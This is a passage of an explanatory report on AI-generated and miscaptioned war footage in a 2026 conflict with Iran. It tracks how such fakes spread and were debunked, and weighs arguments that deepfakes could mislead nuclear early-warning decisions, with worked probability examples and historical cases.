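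International law offers limited protection against wartime deception. It forbids perfidy, the exploitation of an enemy's trust in the protections of the law, for example by faking a Red Cross meeting to set up an ambush. It permits ruses, including false information and bogus orders, and a fabricated explosion is probably closer to a ruse. The calls for civilians to walk to a newly bombed prison are harder to reconcile with the duty to take constant care to spare them.

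Byman and colleagues want any proposal to use a deepfake to go before a group led by the White House, with members from the defence, justice, state and treasury departments and the intelligence services, and perhaps a civil society representative with a security clearance. Such a group might well have asked what would happen to people who obeyed the Evin posts. But the risk of losing credibility restrains a government only if others can prove what it did. David Agranovich of Meta told CyberScoop that commercial firms can run influence campaigns while "hiding the client who's behind them". If a contractor made the Evin clip, its client has so far stayed hidden.

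## Fabricated battle footage in the Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, that day. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at the Gulf states, several of which host American bases. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire that took effect on 8 April, but full-scale fighting resumed on 8 July. In the autumn the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen allied with Iran, attacked the Saudi capital, Riyadh.

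Fabricated footage spread from the first days of the war. On 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, wrote that the war "might have already broken the record" for viral AI-generated images and videos in a conflict. The EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, a survey of fact-checks by European public broadcasters, quotes the remark. It carries some weight because Sardarizadeh had been debunking fakes daily, but it was an impression rather than a count.

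### Counting the fakes

According to BBC Verify, an AI-generated video of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai on fire, with a crowd running from it, drew tens of millions of views. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* reports that BBC Verify put the total for AI-generated war footage and fake satellite pictures at hundreds of millions of views.

By 13 March, New York Times reporters had found over 110 different AI-generated images and videos from the previous two weeks, according to the opening of the newspaper's article, reproduced in Currier's *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (2026). The Decoder's *AI generated war footage is going viral* adds that they came from platforms such as X, TikTok and Facebook. The count is probably a minimum, since reporters can count only what they come across. FDD's *Deepfakes on the Front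 Lines* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, says all of them conveyed a pro-Iranian message. The opening of the Times article says only that they covered every aspect of the fighting.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps a running list of false claims about the war. *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) listed 151 by 28 August. The number of deepfakes can't be worked out from the list, because one claim can cover several clips and some claims involve no AI. The list does record a shift from miscaptioned photos and videos early on to AI-generated ones later.

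The most quoted figure is also the hardest to interpret. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) reports more than 145 million views of pro-Iranian disinformation between 28 February and 7 March, 72% of them on TikTok. Cyabra is an Israeli firm that sells this kind of monitoring. It counted views of some 37,000 items, which it describes in one place as AI-generated or manipulated and in another only as promoting Iran's narrative. Under the looser description, the total might also include genuine footage of a missile launch posted by a sympathiser.

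Cyabra concludes that the campaign did not spread organically. Yet it attributes only about 18 million potential views to content from fake accounts:

18 million ÷ 145 million ≈ 12%.

Potential views and views may not be quite the same measure, but the gap is large, so most of the audience seems to have come through accounts that Cyabra did not identify as fake.

| Count | What it includes | Period | Result |
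|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, in Currier | Different AI-generated images and videos | About two weeks to 13 March | Over 110 |
| Marchl and colleagues | False claims, with or without AI | To 28 August | 151 |
| Cyabra | Posts promoting Iran's narrative | 28 February to 7 March | 37,000 posts, 145 million views |
| BBC Verify, in Jewish News | Views of AI footage and fake satellite pictures | Early in the war | Hundreds of millions |

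None of these counts measures how many viewers believed what they saw.

### The burning aircraft carrier

On 1 March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln with ballistic missiles. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, replied on X the same day that the missiles "didn't even come close" and that the ship was still launching aircraft. By midday on 2 March, an X post saying that Iran had sunk the carrier had 8 million views, according to *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* (Tuquero, 2026), a fact-check for the American site PolitiFact.

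Several different pictures accompanied the claim:

- A 13-second video of a burning ship had been online since 23 June 2025, when it illustrated the same false claim during the twelve-day war. Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, thinks it may come from the military simulation game Arma 3 but could not confirm the source.
- Another video carried the name of an Instagram account that no longer exists. Tuquero found planes with impossible shapes in the water, and a flight deck with no space on one side of the painted lines, where the real ship has space on both. Errors like these suggest an AI generator.
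- A still image dated from June 2013, according to Marchl and colleagues.
- An AI-generated video of missiles hitting the ship spread on TikTok, according to The Cipher Brief.

The game video and the old photograph were the easiest to refute, because footage posted in 2025 cannot show an attack in 2026. That argument does not depend on trusting the American or the Iranian military. Outsiders had less evidence for judging a newly made clip. Reporters could check a claim about the Pentagon by looking out of a window there, but they had no such view of an aircraft carrier in the Arabian Sea. Robert Farley, who teaches national security at the University of Kentucky, told Tuquero that the crew and people on neighbouring ships would have witnessed such an attack. No such accounts had appeared, though a navy at war can limit what its sailors post.

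The hoax continued to circulate after it had been exposed. On 8 September, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) addressed a claim of a new strike in the Sea of Oman that used a video online since at least March. On 3 November, the site's *Old Video Does NOT Show Iranian Attack On U.S. Aircraft Carrier* addressed another AI-generated clip, which the site had already debunked when it accompanied a different claim.

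### The president's telephone call

The carrier footage also reached President Donald Trump. On 16 March he said he had "called the General" to ask why the Abraham Lincoln looked as if it was burning down. The general replied that the ship was not burning and that "not a bullet was ever fired at it", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026). Trump called the episode his "first glimpse of AI and what they've done with it".

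He did not say when he made the call or which general answered. He had probably made it by 15 March, when he denied on his Truth Social platform that Iran had successfully attacked the ship. Ward, in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media*, quotes him as writing that the carrier "was not even shot at".

Nobody has established which clip Trump saw. He blamed AI, and some headlines said a deepfake had fooled him, but the game video would have looked just as alarming to someone who did not know where it came from. His use of the term is also unreliable, because that same weekend he called some real Iranian boats an AI invention. The date doesn't identify the clip either, because several versions had been circulating since the start of March. On 14 March, a spokesman for Iran's armed forces claimed that Iran had "neutralized" the carrier, which may have prompted another round of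 sharing.

If Trump's account is accurate, a false crisis signal reached the head of a nuclear-armed state during a war, and one telephone call was enough to show that it was false. The check worked because the question was about an American ship, and commanders are in regular contact with their own carriers.

The call is less reassuring about how information reached the president. On 1 March, Central Command had publicly denied the attack. Unless Trump called that day, he was asking about a report his military had already denied. The Pentagon would normally have told him about a serious hit on a carrier, so the absence of such a report was itself evidence against one. He asked before acting, but the check depended on his choosing to call and on an officer giving him a plain answer.

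The answer, as Trump retold it, was also not quite right. Trump said that nobody had fired at the ship, but Central Command had said that Iran launched missiles and missed. An attempt to sink a carrier is a grave act even when it fails, and a leader who misunderstands what happened could misjudge the enemy's intentions. There is no sign that Trump considered any military response to the video, and the only evidence for the conversation is his own account.

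Iran's leaders could not contact the USS Abraham Lincoln to verify the claim. Their spokesman was still claiming success two weeks after the first denial. He may have known this was false, or he may have had little information beyond optimistic reports from his own side.

### False damage at real bases

Iran hit the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain on 28 February. The next day the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted a picture that supposedly showed the damage. BBC Verify and the Guardian reported that the picture was AI-generated and showed more destruction than the strike had caused. The Cipher Brief describes a Tehran Times satellite picture of an American radar base in Qatar, made by altering genuine satellite data with AI. These reports may be about the same picture, since sources sometimes confuse the locations of such images.

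A fake of this kind is hard to refute because a flat denial would be false. The fire department near the Pentagon could say there had been no explosion. A spokesman for the Fifth Fleet would have had to either leave the fake unanswered or say how much damage there was, and an accurate answer would have told Iran how well its missiles had worked.

Independent checks are difficult too. Journalists cannot inspect a military base after an attack, so they depend on satellite pictures, and The Decoder reported that genuine ones were disappearing from public view as the fakes spread. Some remained available, and the EBU survey describes how Irish journalists used images that the satellite company Vantor took on 2 March to identify damage at sites including a Saudi oil refinery. Matching a picture to a map exposes many miscaptioned images, but it does not help when the fake is a real satellite picture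 altered to show false damage, because the roads and buildings are still in the right places.

The extent of the damage took months to emerge. According to Willis (2026), in *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video*, CBS's *60 Minutes* reported in November that Iran had struck at least 31 American military and diplomatic sites. Anyone who had concluded in March that pictures of damaged American bases were generally fake would have been badly misled about the damage.

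Misleading footage similarly exaggerated damage to civilian and diplomatic sites. An official said Dubai's airport had suffered "minor damage", but a fabricated video showed a plane and a terminal in flames. Payne (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Burning Plane, Airport Terminal In Dubai*, reports that a detector rated the video 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Witnesses in the city were less helpful than usual because the United Arab Emirates restricts what people may post and some residents deleted their own footage. In Riyadh, two drones caused a "limited fire" at the US embassy on 3 March. People illustrated it with a video of an enormous fireball from before the war, according to Full Fact's *Video of blaze doesn’t show aftermath of drone attack on US embassy*.

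### The airliner in Riyadh

On 8 October the Houthis fired two cruise missiles at King Khalid International Airport in Riyadh, destroying a Saudia airliner. That day an X account posted a video that showed a missile hitting a parked plane and blowing it apart. An Arabic caption presented the video as new footage of the attack.

Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026) compared the video with a press photograph of the wreckage and found that the terminal's roofline and the distance between the plane and the building didn't match. In slow motion, a small service vehicle turned as flat as cardboard when the blast threw it, and the debris shrank as it tumbled across the tarmac. The vehicle's yellow front actually belonged to a lift behind it. Software seems to have merged the two, which suggests that someone added the explosion to an existing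 scene.

Lead Stories also ran the video or stills from it through five detection tools, including Google's and OpenAI's. None gave a strong signal that the video was AI-generated, but a comparison with one reliable photograph exposed it within a day. On 15 October, Full Fact also concluded in *AI video of plane at Riyadh airport exploding circulates online* (2026) that the video was AI-generated.

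By then the airport had come under attack again, on 10 and 11 October. Full Fact's *Old and fake videos shared as Riyadh airport attacks* (2026) found an AI-generated clip and old footage of Dubai's airport among the videos people shared. One compilation also contained a genuine video of the recent attacks. Israel National News' *Footage shows deadly Houthi missile strike on Riyadh airport* (2026) reported that the television channel Al Arabiya had published footage of a strike on the airport that killed at least 13 people and injured more than 300. People who had just learned that the video of the exploding airliner was fake now had to decide whether to believe real footage from the same airport.

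After a Houthi attack on Riyadh on 18 November, a video appeared to show damage to the PIF Tower, a skyscraper in the city. Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026) found that established news outlets covering the attack had not used the clip. This time, two online tools indicated that it was edited or AI-generated.

### Clips that changed sides

People reused some fakes after the events they first illustrated had passed. On 9 August an X account called "Iran Mil Updates" posted an old AI-generated video as an Iranian strike on Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv. Annie Lab's *Dated AI video used to falsely claim Iran struck Israeli airport* (2026) reports that the post drew over 2,200 likes and 600 reposts, and that the claim also appeared in Russian and Arabic.

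Three other clips first appeared on 2 March as computer-generated depictions of missile attacks on Israel. The caption described them as "render footage showing a possible scenario", and words in the corner of the picture also identified them as a render. Others later shared them as real attacks on Israel and on Russia. After the United States struck 140 Iranian targets on 11 July, the same clips appeared in a compilation about American strikes on Iran, alongside genuine footage of Israeli strikes in Gaza and Lebanon, according to Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026).

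The accurate label remained in the picture after the clips left the original post, but it had little effect. It may have been too small to notice on a phone, or viewers may have taken the words "Armed Forces Archives" beside it as a sign that the footage was official.

### Who made the footage

Governments and their outlets published some of it openly. Besides the Tehran Times, the Iranian embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a bloodstained schoolbag after an attack on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to the EBU survey, Google's detector traced the picture to one of the company's own tools. Iran's opponents also used AI. The official account of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who does not speak Persian, posted a 72-second video in which he appeared to urge Iranians in Persian to overthrow their government. The video combined genuine pictures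 with a synthetic voice. On 15 November, Trump posted an AI-generated video of American soldiers kneeling in prayer on a runway, which had been on TikTok since April.

Much of this material was propaganda that did not rely on making viewers believe an attack had happened. Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* distinguishes fakes that try to deceive from obviously artificial images that promote a point of view. A grainy clip of a burning ship might convince an officer that an attack is under way, while a cartoonish video mocking Trump is unlikely to.

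The role of covert networks is disputed. FDD asserts that networks linked to the Iranian government produced most of the fakes and that Russian and Chinese accounts amplified them. Marchl and colleagues found that Iranian state media was the source of only a few claims on NewsGuard's list, even though most favoured Iran. Both could be right, since a government can work through anonymous accounts, but FDD's brief gives no count to support "most".

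Cyabra found more evidence of coordination: identical videos and captions on many accounts, and bursts of more than a thousand posts within an hour or two. One TikTok account had been silent for months before it began posting AI-generated videos of attacks at the outbreak of war. The account claimed to be in Los Angeles, but Cyabra placed it in Iran. Its posts drew 3.3 million views, 2.9 million of them on a single video. Several captions seemed to include the user's prompts to the video generator, which would be careless for a professional operation.

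Shared captions and hashtags are weaker evidence than they look, because people who want views also copy whatever is already popular. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* notes that X and other platforms pay some users based on how many people see their posts. It also says that false content fills the gap between public demand for news of the war and the supply of reliable information. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had traced 31 hacked accounts to one man in Pakistan. The man had renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, the day before the war began, and used them to post AI-generated war videos.

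People who post fake footage for money don't need to support Iran. Images of burning American ships and Gulf skyscrapers attract attention whoever wins, which may explain part of the pro-Iranian slant that NewsGuard and Cyabra found. The money motive also explains why X threatened early in March to stop payments to accounts that posted unlabelled AI war videos. Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation at Northwestern University in Qatar, suggested a political motive as well. He told Ward that images exaggerating Iran's successes might be meant to frighten Gulf states into pressing for an end to the fighting.

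### The prime minister with six fingers

The large number of fakes also led people to reject genuine footage. On 13 March, Netanyahu's office released a low-quality video of him speaking. Some viewers thought they saw six fingers on one hand, a common error in early AI-generated images, and concluded that the video was a deepfake and that Netanyahu was dead.

The supposed extra finger was poor evidence because generators rarely made that mistake by 2026, and a blurred hand in a poor recording can easily seem to have one. Still, Khamenei's death in the first strikes had made the rumour of another leader's death plausible, and Netanyahu's own account had recently posted a video with a synthetic voice.

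On 15 March the prime minister released a video from a coffee shop in which he joked about his supposed death. Some people called that fake too. According to Marchl and colleagues, the detection company GetReal Security found no indication of AI, and other pictures and videos of the visit matched the video. These other recordings are better evidence than the software analysis or the prime minister's word because they do not depend on either. Ward found that speculation about his death still continued online. New videos had also failed to end the rumours about the Sudanese commander Hemedti.

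False claims that a wartime leader is dead are a kind of false crisis signal, since they suggest that nobody is in charge. Israel's ministers and generals could contact Netanyahu directly, so they didn't need to examine his fingers in videos for signs of fabrication. Foreign officials with good contacts in Jerusalem could ask them, while members of the public had only more video to go on.

On 15 March, Trump said that the "kamikaze boats" in Iranian footage did not exist. Cai (2026), in *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*, reports that Reuters had verified images from the Iraqi port of Basra in which explosive-laden Iranian boats appeared to attack two fuel tankers. At least one crew member died. Trump also said that a rally of a supposed 250,000 people for Iran's new supreme leader was "totally AI generated" and never took place. Reuters could not find Western reports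 with that attendance figure, but it had published photographs of large crowds in Tehran.

Trump also accused Iran of inventing strikes on ships to raise the price of oil, according to CBS News' *Trump accuses Iran of making up fake strikes on ships*. Iran may have invented some, but on 18 November, Crosscheck's *MeidasTouch on Hormuz, Hidden Marine Casualties, and the Oil Crisis* (2026) confirmed that Iranian attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz were real. It also found that an American media outlet had mixed reports of them with Iranian propaganda. Of the 18 claims it checked, eight were true or mostly true and six were contested.

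The Minab school attack shows the harm such doubt can do. American strikes hit the school on 28 February, and Iranian authorities reported at least 165 deaths, most of them girls. People then called genuine photographs of the destruction and the graves fake, and chatbots sometimes labelled them fake too. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot and Alimardani, 2026) argues that generative AI lets every side replace documented reality with lasting doubt. The Iranian embassy's fake picture of a schoolbag made this easier by giving anyone who wanted to deny the deaths a real example of fakery to point to.

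## Whether a fabricated image could set off a nuclear crisis

No known deepfake has set off a nuclear crisis. The argument that one could depends on how governments learn of an attack, how long leaders have to respond, and what else they look at in the meantime. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes this argument in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025). Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports a similar warning from a leader of American special operations forces. Some steps in the argument are well documented, but others are guesses about how frightened people would behave.

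### How a nuclear state learns of an attack

The United States would probably first learn of a missile attack from satellites, which detect the heat of a launch. Ground radars would then pick up the missiles in flight. Because the two kinds of sensor work differently, a fault in one is unlikely to show up in the other, so staff use each to check the other. A warning centre assesses the readings and alerts the national command if they look serious, and officers then brief the president. Technology for Global Security's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019), the record of an October 2018 workshop, describes this sequence. Software already does part of the detecting and tracking, but people still interpret the results, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026).

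A long-range missile takes up to 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take only 10 to 15. The workshop report estimates that everything from detection to the president's decision would take at least 13 minutes and more likely 15. Ordering and launching a response would take at least another four to eight:

13 + 4 = 17 minutes at the fastest, or 15 + 8 = 23 minutes.

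That leaves 7 to 13 minutes to spare if the missile has a 30-minute flight. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine, the first warheads land before any response is launched.

American and Russian forces can both "launch on warning", which means firing as soon as sensors detect incoming missiles. An American president may also wait until a weapon has struck, as Dumbacher points out, but waiting could mean losing most of the force in a massive attack. The president needs no one's agreement to order a launch, and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

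False alarms are routine in nuclear early warning. The workshop report counts 1,152 moderately serious ones in the United States from 1977 to 1984, or about 144 a year, and none led to a launch.

The best-known Soviet case came in September 1983, when a satellite early warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the shift, had to assess the warning before it went to the leaders in Moscow. He decided that it was false, though he could not be certain. He later explained that the system showed only five missiles, far fewer than he expected in a real first strike, and that ground radar had not confirmed them.

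A convincing video of missiles rising from American silos might have made Petrov less willing to trust his own reasoning.

### Corrupted data or changed expectations

A fabricated image could contaminate the warning data, or it could change what leaders believe before an ambiguous warning arrives. Stanford researcher Herbert Lin separates these dangers in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listing interference with nuclear command systems and disinformation aimed at decision-makers as different ways an adversary might use AI.

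Contaminating the data is the harder of the two because infrared sensors and radars do not take in social media posts. Someone who wanted to create a false missile track would have to break into the system. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes how a third party might in theory use AI-assisted hacking to attack warning satellites and radars. Such an attack is a serious concern, but it would not involve a fabricated image.

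A fake image could end up alongside sensor readings if software merged those readings with other material. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections analysts might miss. If the other intelligence ever included pictures from the internet, a fake could appear on the same screen as a radar track, and the software might already have marked the two as related.

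Agahi also sees benefits in such tools. The defence company Northrop Grumman has been developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks, and other programs could spot a faulty sensor. Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning altogether. Her main reason is that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so developers would have to train a detection system on missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data. She also cites research in which people with average knowledge of AI tended to defer to its output. Her objection about training data seems weaker for Northrop Grumman's software, because missile tests provide data on what a missile looks like in flight, though not on what an adversary intends.

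Changing a leader's expectations requires no access to any military system. A fake only has to reach the leader, or someone who briefs the leader, before or during the warning.

### Dumbacher's steps

Dumbacher's case that a deepfake on open media could lead to a nuclear launch runs roughly as follows:

1. Early warning sensors detect something that might be a threat, such as a Russian missile test or a Chinese live-fire exercise.
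2. Officials try to verify it with classified and unclassified sources. They look at satellite data on known military sites and recent statements by foreign leaders, and they check social media and foreign news for accounts from the ground.
3. A deepfake is among the material they find, or the president has already seen it on a phone.
4. Officers, civil servants and political appointees choose what to pass upward and how to present it.
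5. The president, with minutes to decide, takes the test for the start of an attack, or the exercise for an attack on an ally.
6. The president orders a launch.

The opening steps are the most plausible, since tests and exercises happen all the time and officials would be unlikely to ignore public reports. It is less certain that leaders would believe a deepfake. Dumbacher notes that Donald Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes, but a president who shares a clip for effect does not necessarily believe it. She cites as precedents a 2022 deepfake of Ukraine's president surrendering and a 2023 deepfake of Russia's president announcing a mobilisation. Neither is known to have changed a military decision.

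The weakest step in the argument is the one from a mistaken belief to a nuclear launch. A leader who wrongly thinks that China has attacked an ally has many possible responses short of nuclear weapons, and would normally hear from commanders in the region. The argument better explains how a crisis might start or get worse, because a leader needs far less conviction to put forces on alert than to fire missiles. The other side can detect an alert and may respond with its own.

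Most of Dumbacher's remedies are meant to give leaders more time or better information. She wants participants in emergency conference calls to consider only verified, unaltered data. She also suggests requiring a president to confer with congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or requiring time for intelligence staff to validate the information behind it. She argues that the United States can accept the delay because enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back.

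### Lin's three scenarios

In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 2026), Lin is more concerned about a large number of plausible fakes than a single convincing one. Language models let people with little expertise produce enormous volumes of false text, and increasingly pictures and video. Analysts then have to treat each plausible lead as potentially meaningful, which leaves less time for the real ones and pushes them towards quick judgements. The false material shapes their first assessments, which go into crisis briefings and affect how leaders interpret later information. Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) reprints the passages on this overload.

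His three hypothetical scenarios concern Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe, according to a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, writes that AI in these scenarios shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and destabilises the signals nuclear states use to show each other their intentions.

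Lin's mechanism would meet different obstacles in each place:

- **Taiwan.** China already holds large exercises nearby, so a fabricated clip of a strike could attach itself to real missile launches. Participants in the 2018 workshop imagined a similar crisis in which American officials had to work out whether Chinese missiles in the air were nuclear or conventional, and whether they would hit Guam and Okinawa or land in the sea. Sensors could help with the second question, since a missile's path indicates where it will fall. They could not see inside the warhead, so officials would have to infer the answer from what they believed about China's intentions.
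- **Korea.** North Korea has no long-range sensors. The workshop report suggests that its first warning of incoming missiles or bombers might come from Twitter or Facebook. A fabricated picture of American bombers taking off would therefore face less contradiction in Pyongyang than a picture of North Korean missiles would face in Washington.
- **Europe.** A NATO exercise involves real troops and aircraft, so Russian intelligence would find movements consistent with a fake that presented the exercise as cover for an attack. Russia has its own satellites and radars to look for missiles, but they would not reveal what the troops planned to do next.

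In all three scenarios, much of the alarm comes from a real but ambiguous event. This makes them more plausible than a scenario in which a video alone convinces a government that war has begun, but it also makes the fake's effect hard to isolate, because a frightened government might misread an exercise even without the fake.

Lin overstates the risk when he writes that synthetic content often has more impact on early assessments and briefings than traditional intelligence. The record so far suggests the opposite. During the Iran war, one telephone call to a general corrected Trump's impression that an American carrier was burning. Lin's point about overload is easier to accept, since fact-checkers had the same problem when hundreds of clips circulated at once. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, repeat the concern about leaders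 receiving too much information and add that AI may speed up escalation.

### What independent confirmation is worth

Two pieces of evidence that point the same way are far more convincing than one, but only if neither influenced the other. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this condition matters.

Suppose that before any warning the odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000. An image of the attack appears online, and such an image is 20 times likelier to appear if the attack is real than if it isn't. A sensor then gives a reading that is 1,000 times likelier if the attack is real. If the image and the reading are independent, an analyst can multiply:

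1/10,000 × 20 × 1,000 = 2, or odds of 2 to 1 that the attack is real.

That is a probability of 67%, so a leader who launched on that basis would still have a one-in-three chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

The figure of 20 depends on how common fakes are. It would be right if a picture like this turned up in 80% of real attacks and in 4% of equally tense moments without an attack. If cheap video generators raised the 4% to 40%, the picture would be only twice as likely in a real attack as without one, and the odds would fall to 1 to 5. If the picture were equally likely with or without an attack, the analyst would learn nothing from it. After the first weeks of the Iran war, a video of a burning American ship must have been close to worthless as evidence.

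The figure of 1,000 assumes that a false reading occurs once in 1,000 comparable moments. But many readings are ambiguous and have to be interpreted, and an analyst who has just seen the picture may be quicker to call a faint trace a missile. If false readings rose to one in 50, the reading would be only 50 times more likely in a real attack than when there is none.

| Situation | Weight of the image | Weight of the sensor reading | Odds of attack | Probability |
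|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and reading sound and independent | 20 | 1,000 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Fakes common | 2 | 1,000 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Image worthless | 1 | 1,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Reading interpreted through a sound image | 20 | 50 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Reading interpreted through a worthless image | 1 | 50 | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |

The danger is in the last row, where the leader hears that a picture and a sensor agree and may reasonably conclude that an attack is twice as likely as not. The evidence supports odds of only 1 to 200, so the leader's odds are 400 times too high. This error arises even though nobody in the chain has lied and nobody has tampered with the sensor.

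Fakes can also do harm before the warning arrives. If a week of false reports persuades a leader that the starting odds are 1 to 1,000 instead of 1 to 10,000, the same sensor reading raises them to even, even if no fake image accompanies it. In a real crisis the starting odds may be higher for good reasons, and it is hard to tell those reasons apart from the false reports.

A second type of sensor corrects much of this. Suppose radar would detect a real attack 95% of the time and almost never shows missiles that are not there. If the radar stays blank, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 20, from 2 to 1 back to 1 to 10. Petrov used the same reasoning in 1983. But a blank radar is weak evidence until missiles would have come within its range, which takes several minutes.

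### A nuclear warning over a false headline, December 2016

A false story has already led a minister in a nuclear-armed state to issue a nuclear warning. In December 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent ground troops into Syria. Dawn pointed out that the article's headline named the current minister, while its first paragraph attributed the threat to a former one, Moshe Ya'alon.

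Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Friday: "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too." Israel's defence ministry answered on Saturday that the report was entirely false, according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*. A retired Pakistani diplomat, Ali Sarwar Naqvi, said that Asif should have consulted the foreign ministry first. Asif deleted the tweet, according to *Fake News, Real Consequences* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington.

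An analyst at the security company FireEye later linked AWD News to an Iranian influence operation, The Express Tribune reported. This does not show that Iran meant to provoke a nuclear exchange, since the site may have published whatever made Israel look bad.

The episode is good evidence for one part of the deepfake argument, that a fake can fool a senior official of a nuclear state. Asif took a crude text for real and responded in public without checking it, so a convincing video could presumably have fooled him too. He was again defence minister in May 2025, when he cited social media as evidence that Pakistan had shot down Indian jets. But in 2016 he only posted a tweet, which is far less serious than ordering a launch. The two countries were not in a crisis, and there was no sensor reading whose interpretation the story could have affected. The correction came the next day, which was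 soon enough then but would be far too late for a leader with half an hour to decide.

### The "dirty bomb" claims of October 2022

In the autumn of 2022, after Ukraine had recaptured large areas, Russia's defence minister told NATO counterparts in calls that Ukraine was preparing a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. On 24 October Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov said two Ukrainian organisations were in the "final stage" of making the bomb and that Kyiv planned to blame Moscow for the explosion, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022). Russia's ambassador to the United Nations then asked for a Security Council meeting.

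There was no evidence of the dirty bomb that Russian officials alleged. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, reported that France, Britain and the United States had rejected the claim in a joint statement. Russian officials kept repeating it. *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated* (Bunn, 2022) cites a statement by Russia's ambassador in Washington on 8 November and rebuts the claims in detail.

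Polina Sinovets, who studied the episode for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks the world came very close to a second Cuban Missile Crisis. According to the Bulletin's (2026) summary of her account, Vladimir Putin used the false claim to justify in advance a possible Russian tactical nuclear strike. Drollette adds that Russia had a military motive, because it had to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 soldiers across the Dnipro River from part of Kherson and a nuclear threat might discourage Ukraine from destroying them on the way. CSIS's *Six Days in October* also notes that the accusations followed two months of Russian setbacks, and calls them a dramatic shift in Russian signalling.

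Drollette says that Putin used deepfakes as well as other disinformation. But the claims that drew the diplomatic response were made in telephone calls, a general's statement and a letter, so the episode is better evidence about false allegations than about fabricated images.

Russia's allegation that Ukraine was building a bomb also differs from a false alarm. Russia's leaders were in a position to know that they had no evidence, so nobody had deceived them into fearing an attack. The risk was that other governments might think Russia was building a pretext for a nuclear strike, which would give them reason to prepare for one. A fabricated video of Ukrainian technicians assembling a bomb might have persuaded more people abroad, but it would also have given investigators something specific to disprove. Western governments rejected the allegation because they distrusted Russia, and they would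 have distrusted a video from Russia too.

### Nuclear alerts on hacked phones, November 2026

On the evening of 1 November 2026, users of Air Alert, a Ukrainian app that warns of incoming missiles and drones, received messages about radiation, a chemical hazard and street fighting in Kyiv. One message warned of a possible strike by Oreshnik, a Russian ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps* that the alerts used the app's familiar voice. The app had 6.6 million active users in January.

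About three hours later, hackers sent Russians similar warnings through the emergencies ministry's app. The warnings announced the launch of nuclear warheads and told people to stock up on three weeks of food and to shelter in basements. They reached at least ten regions, including St Petersburg and the area around Moscow, according to The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026). They contained profanity and named the delivery system as P1-SUN, a Ukrainian drone for shooting down other drones. A group in Kyiv calling itself DC8044 claimed the Russian hack, and another called Hitcore Corp claimed the Ukrainian one. The Insider found no confirmation that the same people were behind both.

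Both governments said that their main public warning systems were working normally. Those systems are separate from the sensors that look for missiles, so Russian commanders could not have learned anything about an attack from the false alerts. But foreign analysts who saw a Russian ministry sending people to basements might have wondered whether Moscow expected retaliation for something it was about to do. There is no sign that anyone drew that conclusion, and the profanity in the alerts would have made it less likely.

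### Why sceptics doubt the argument

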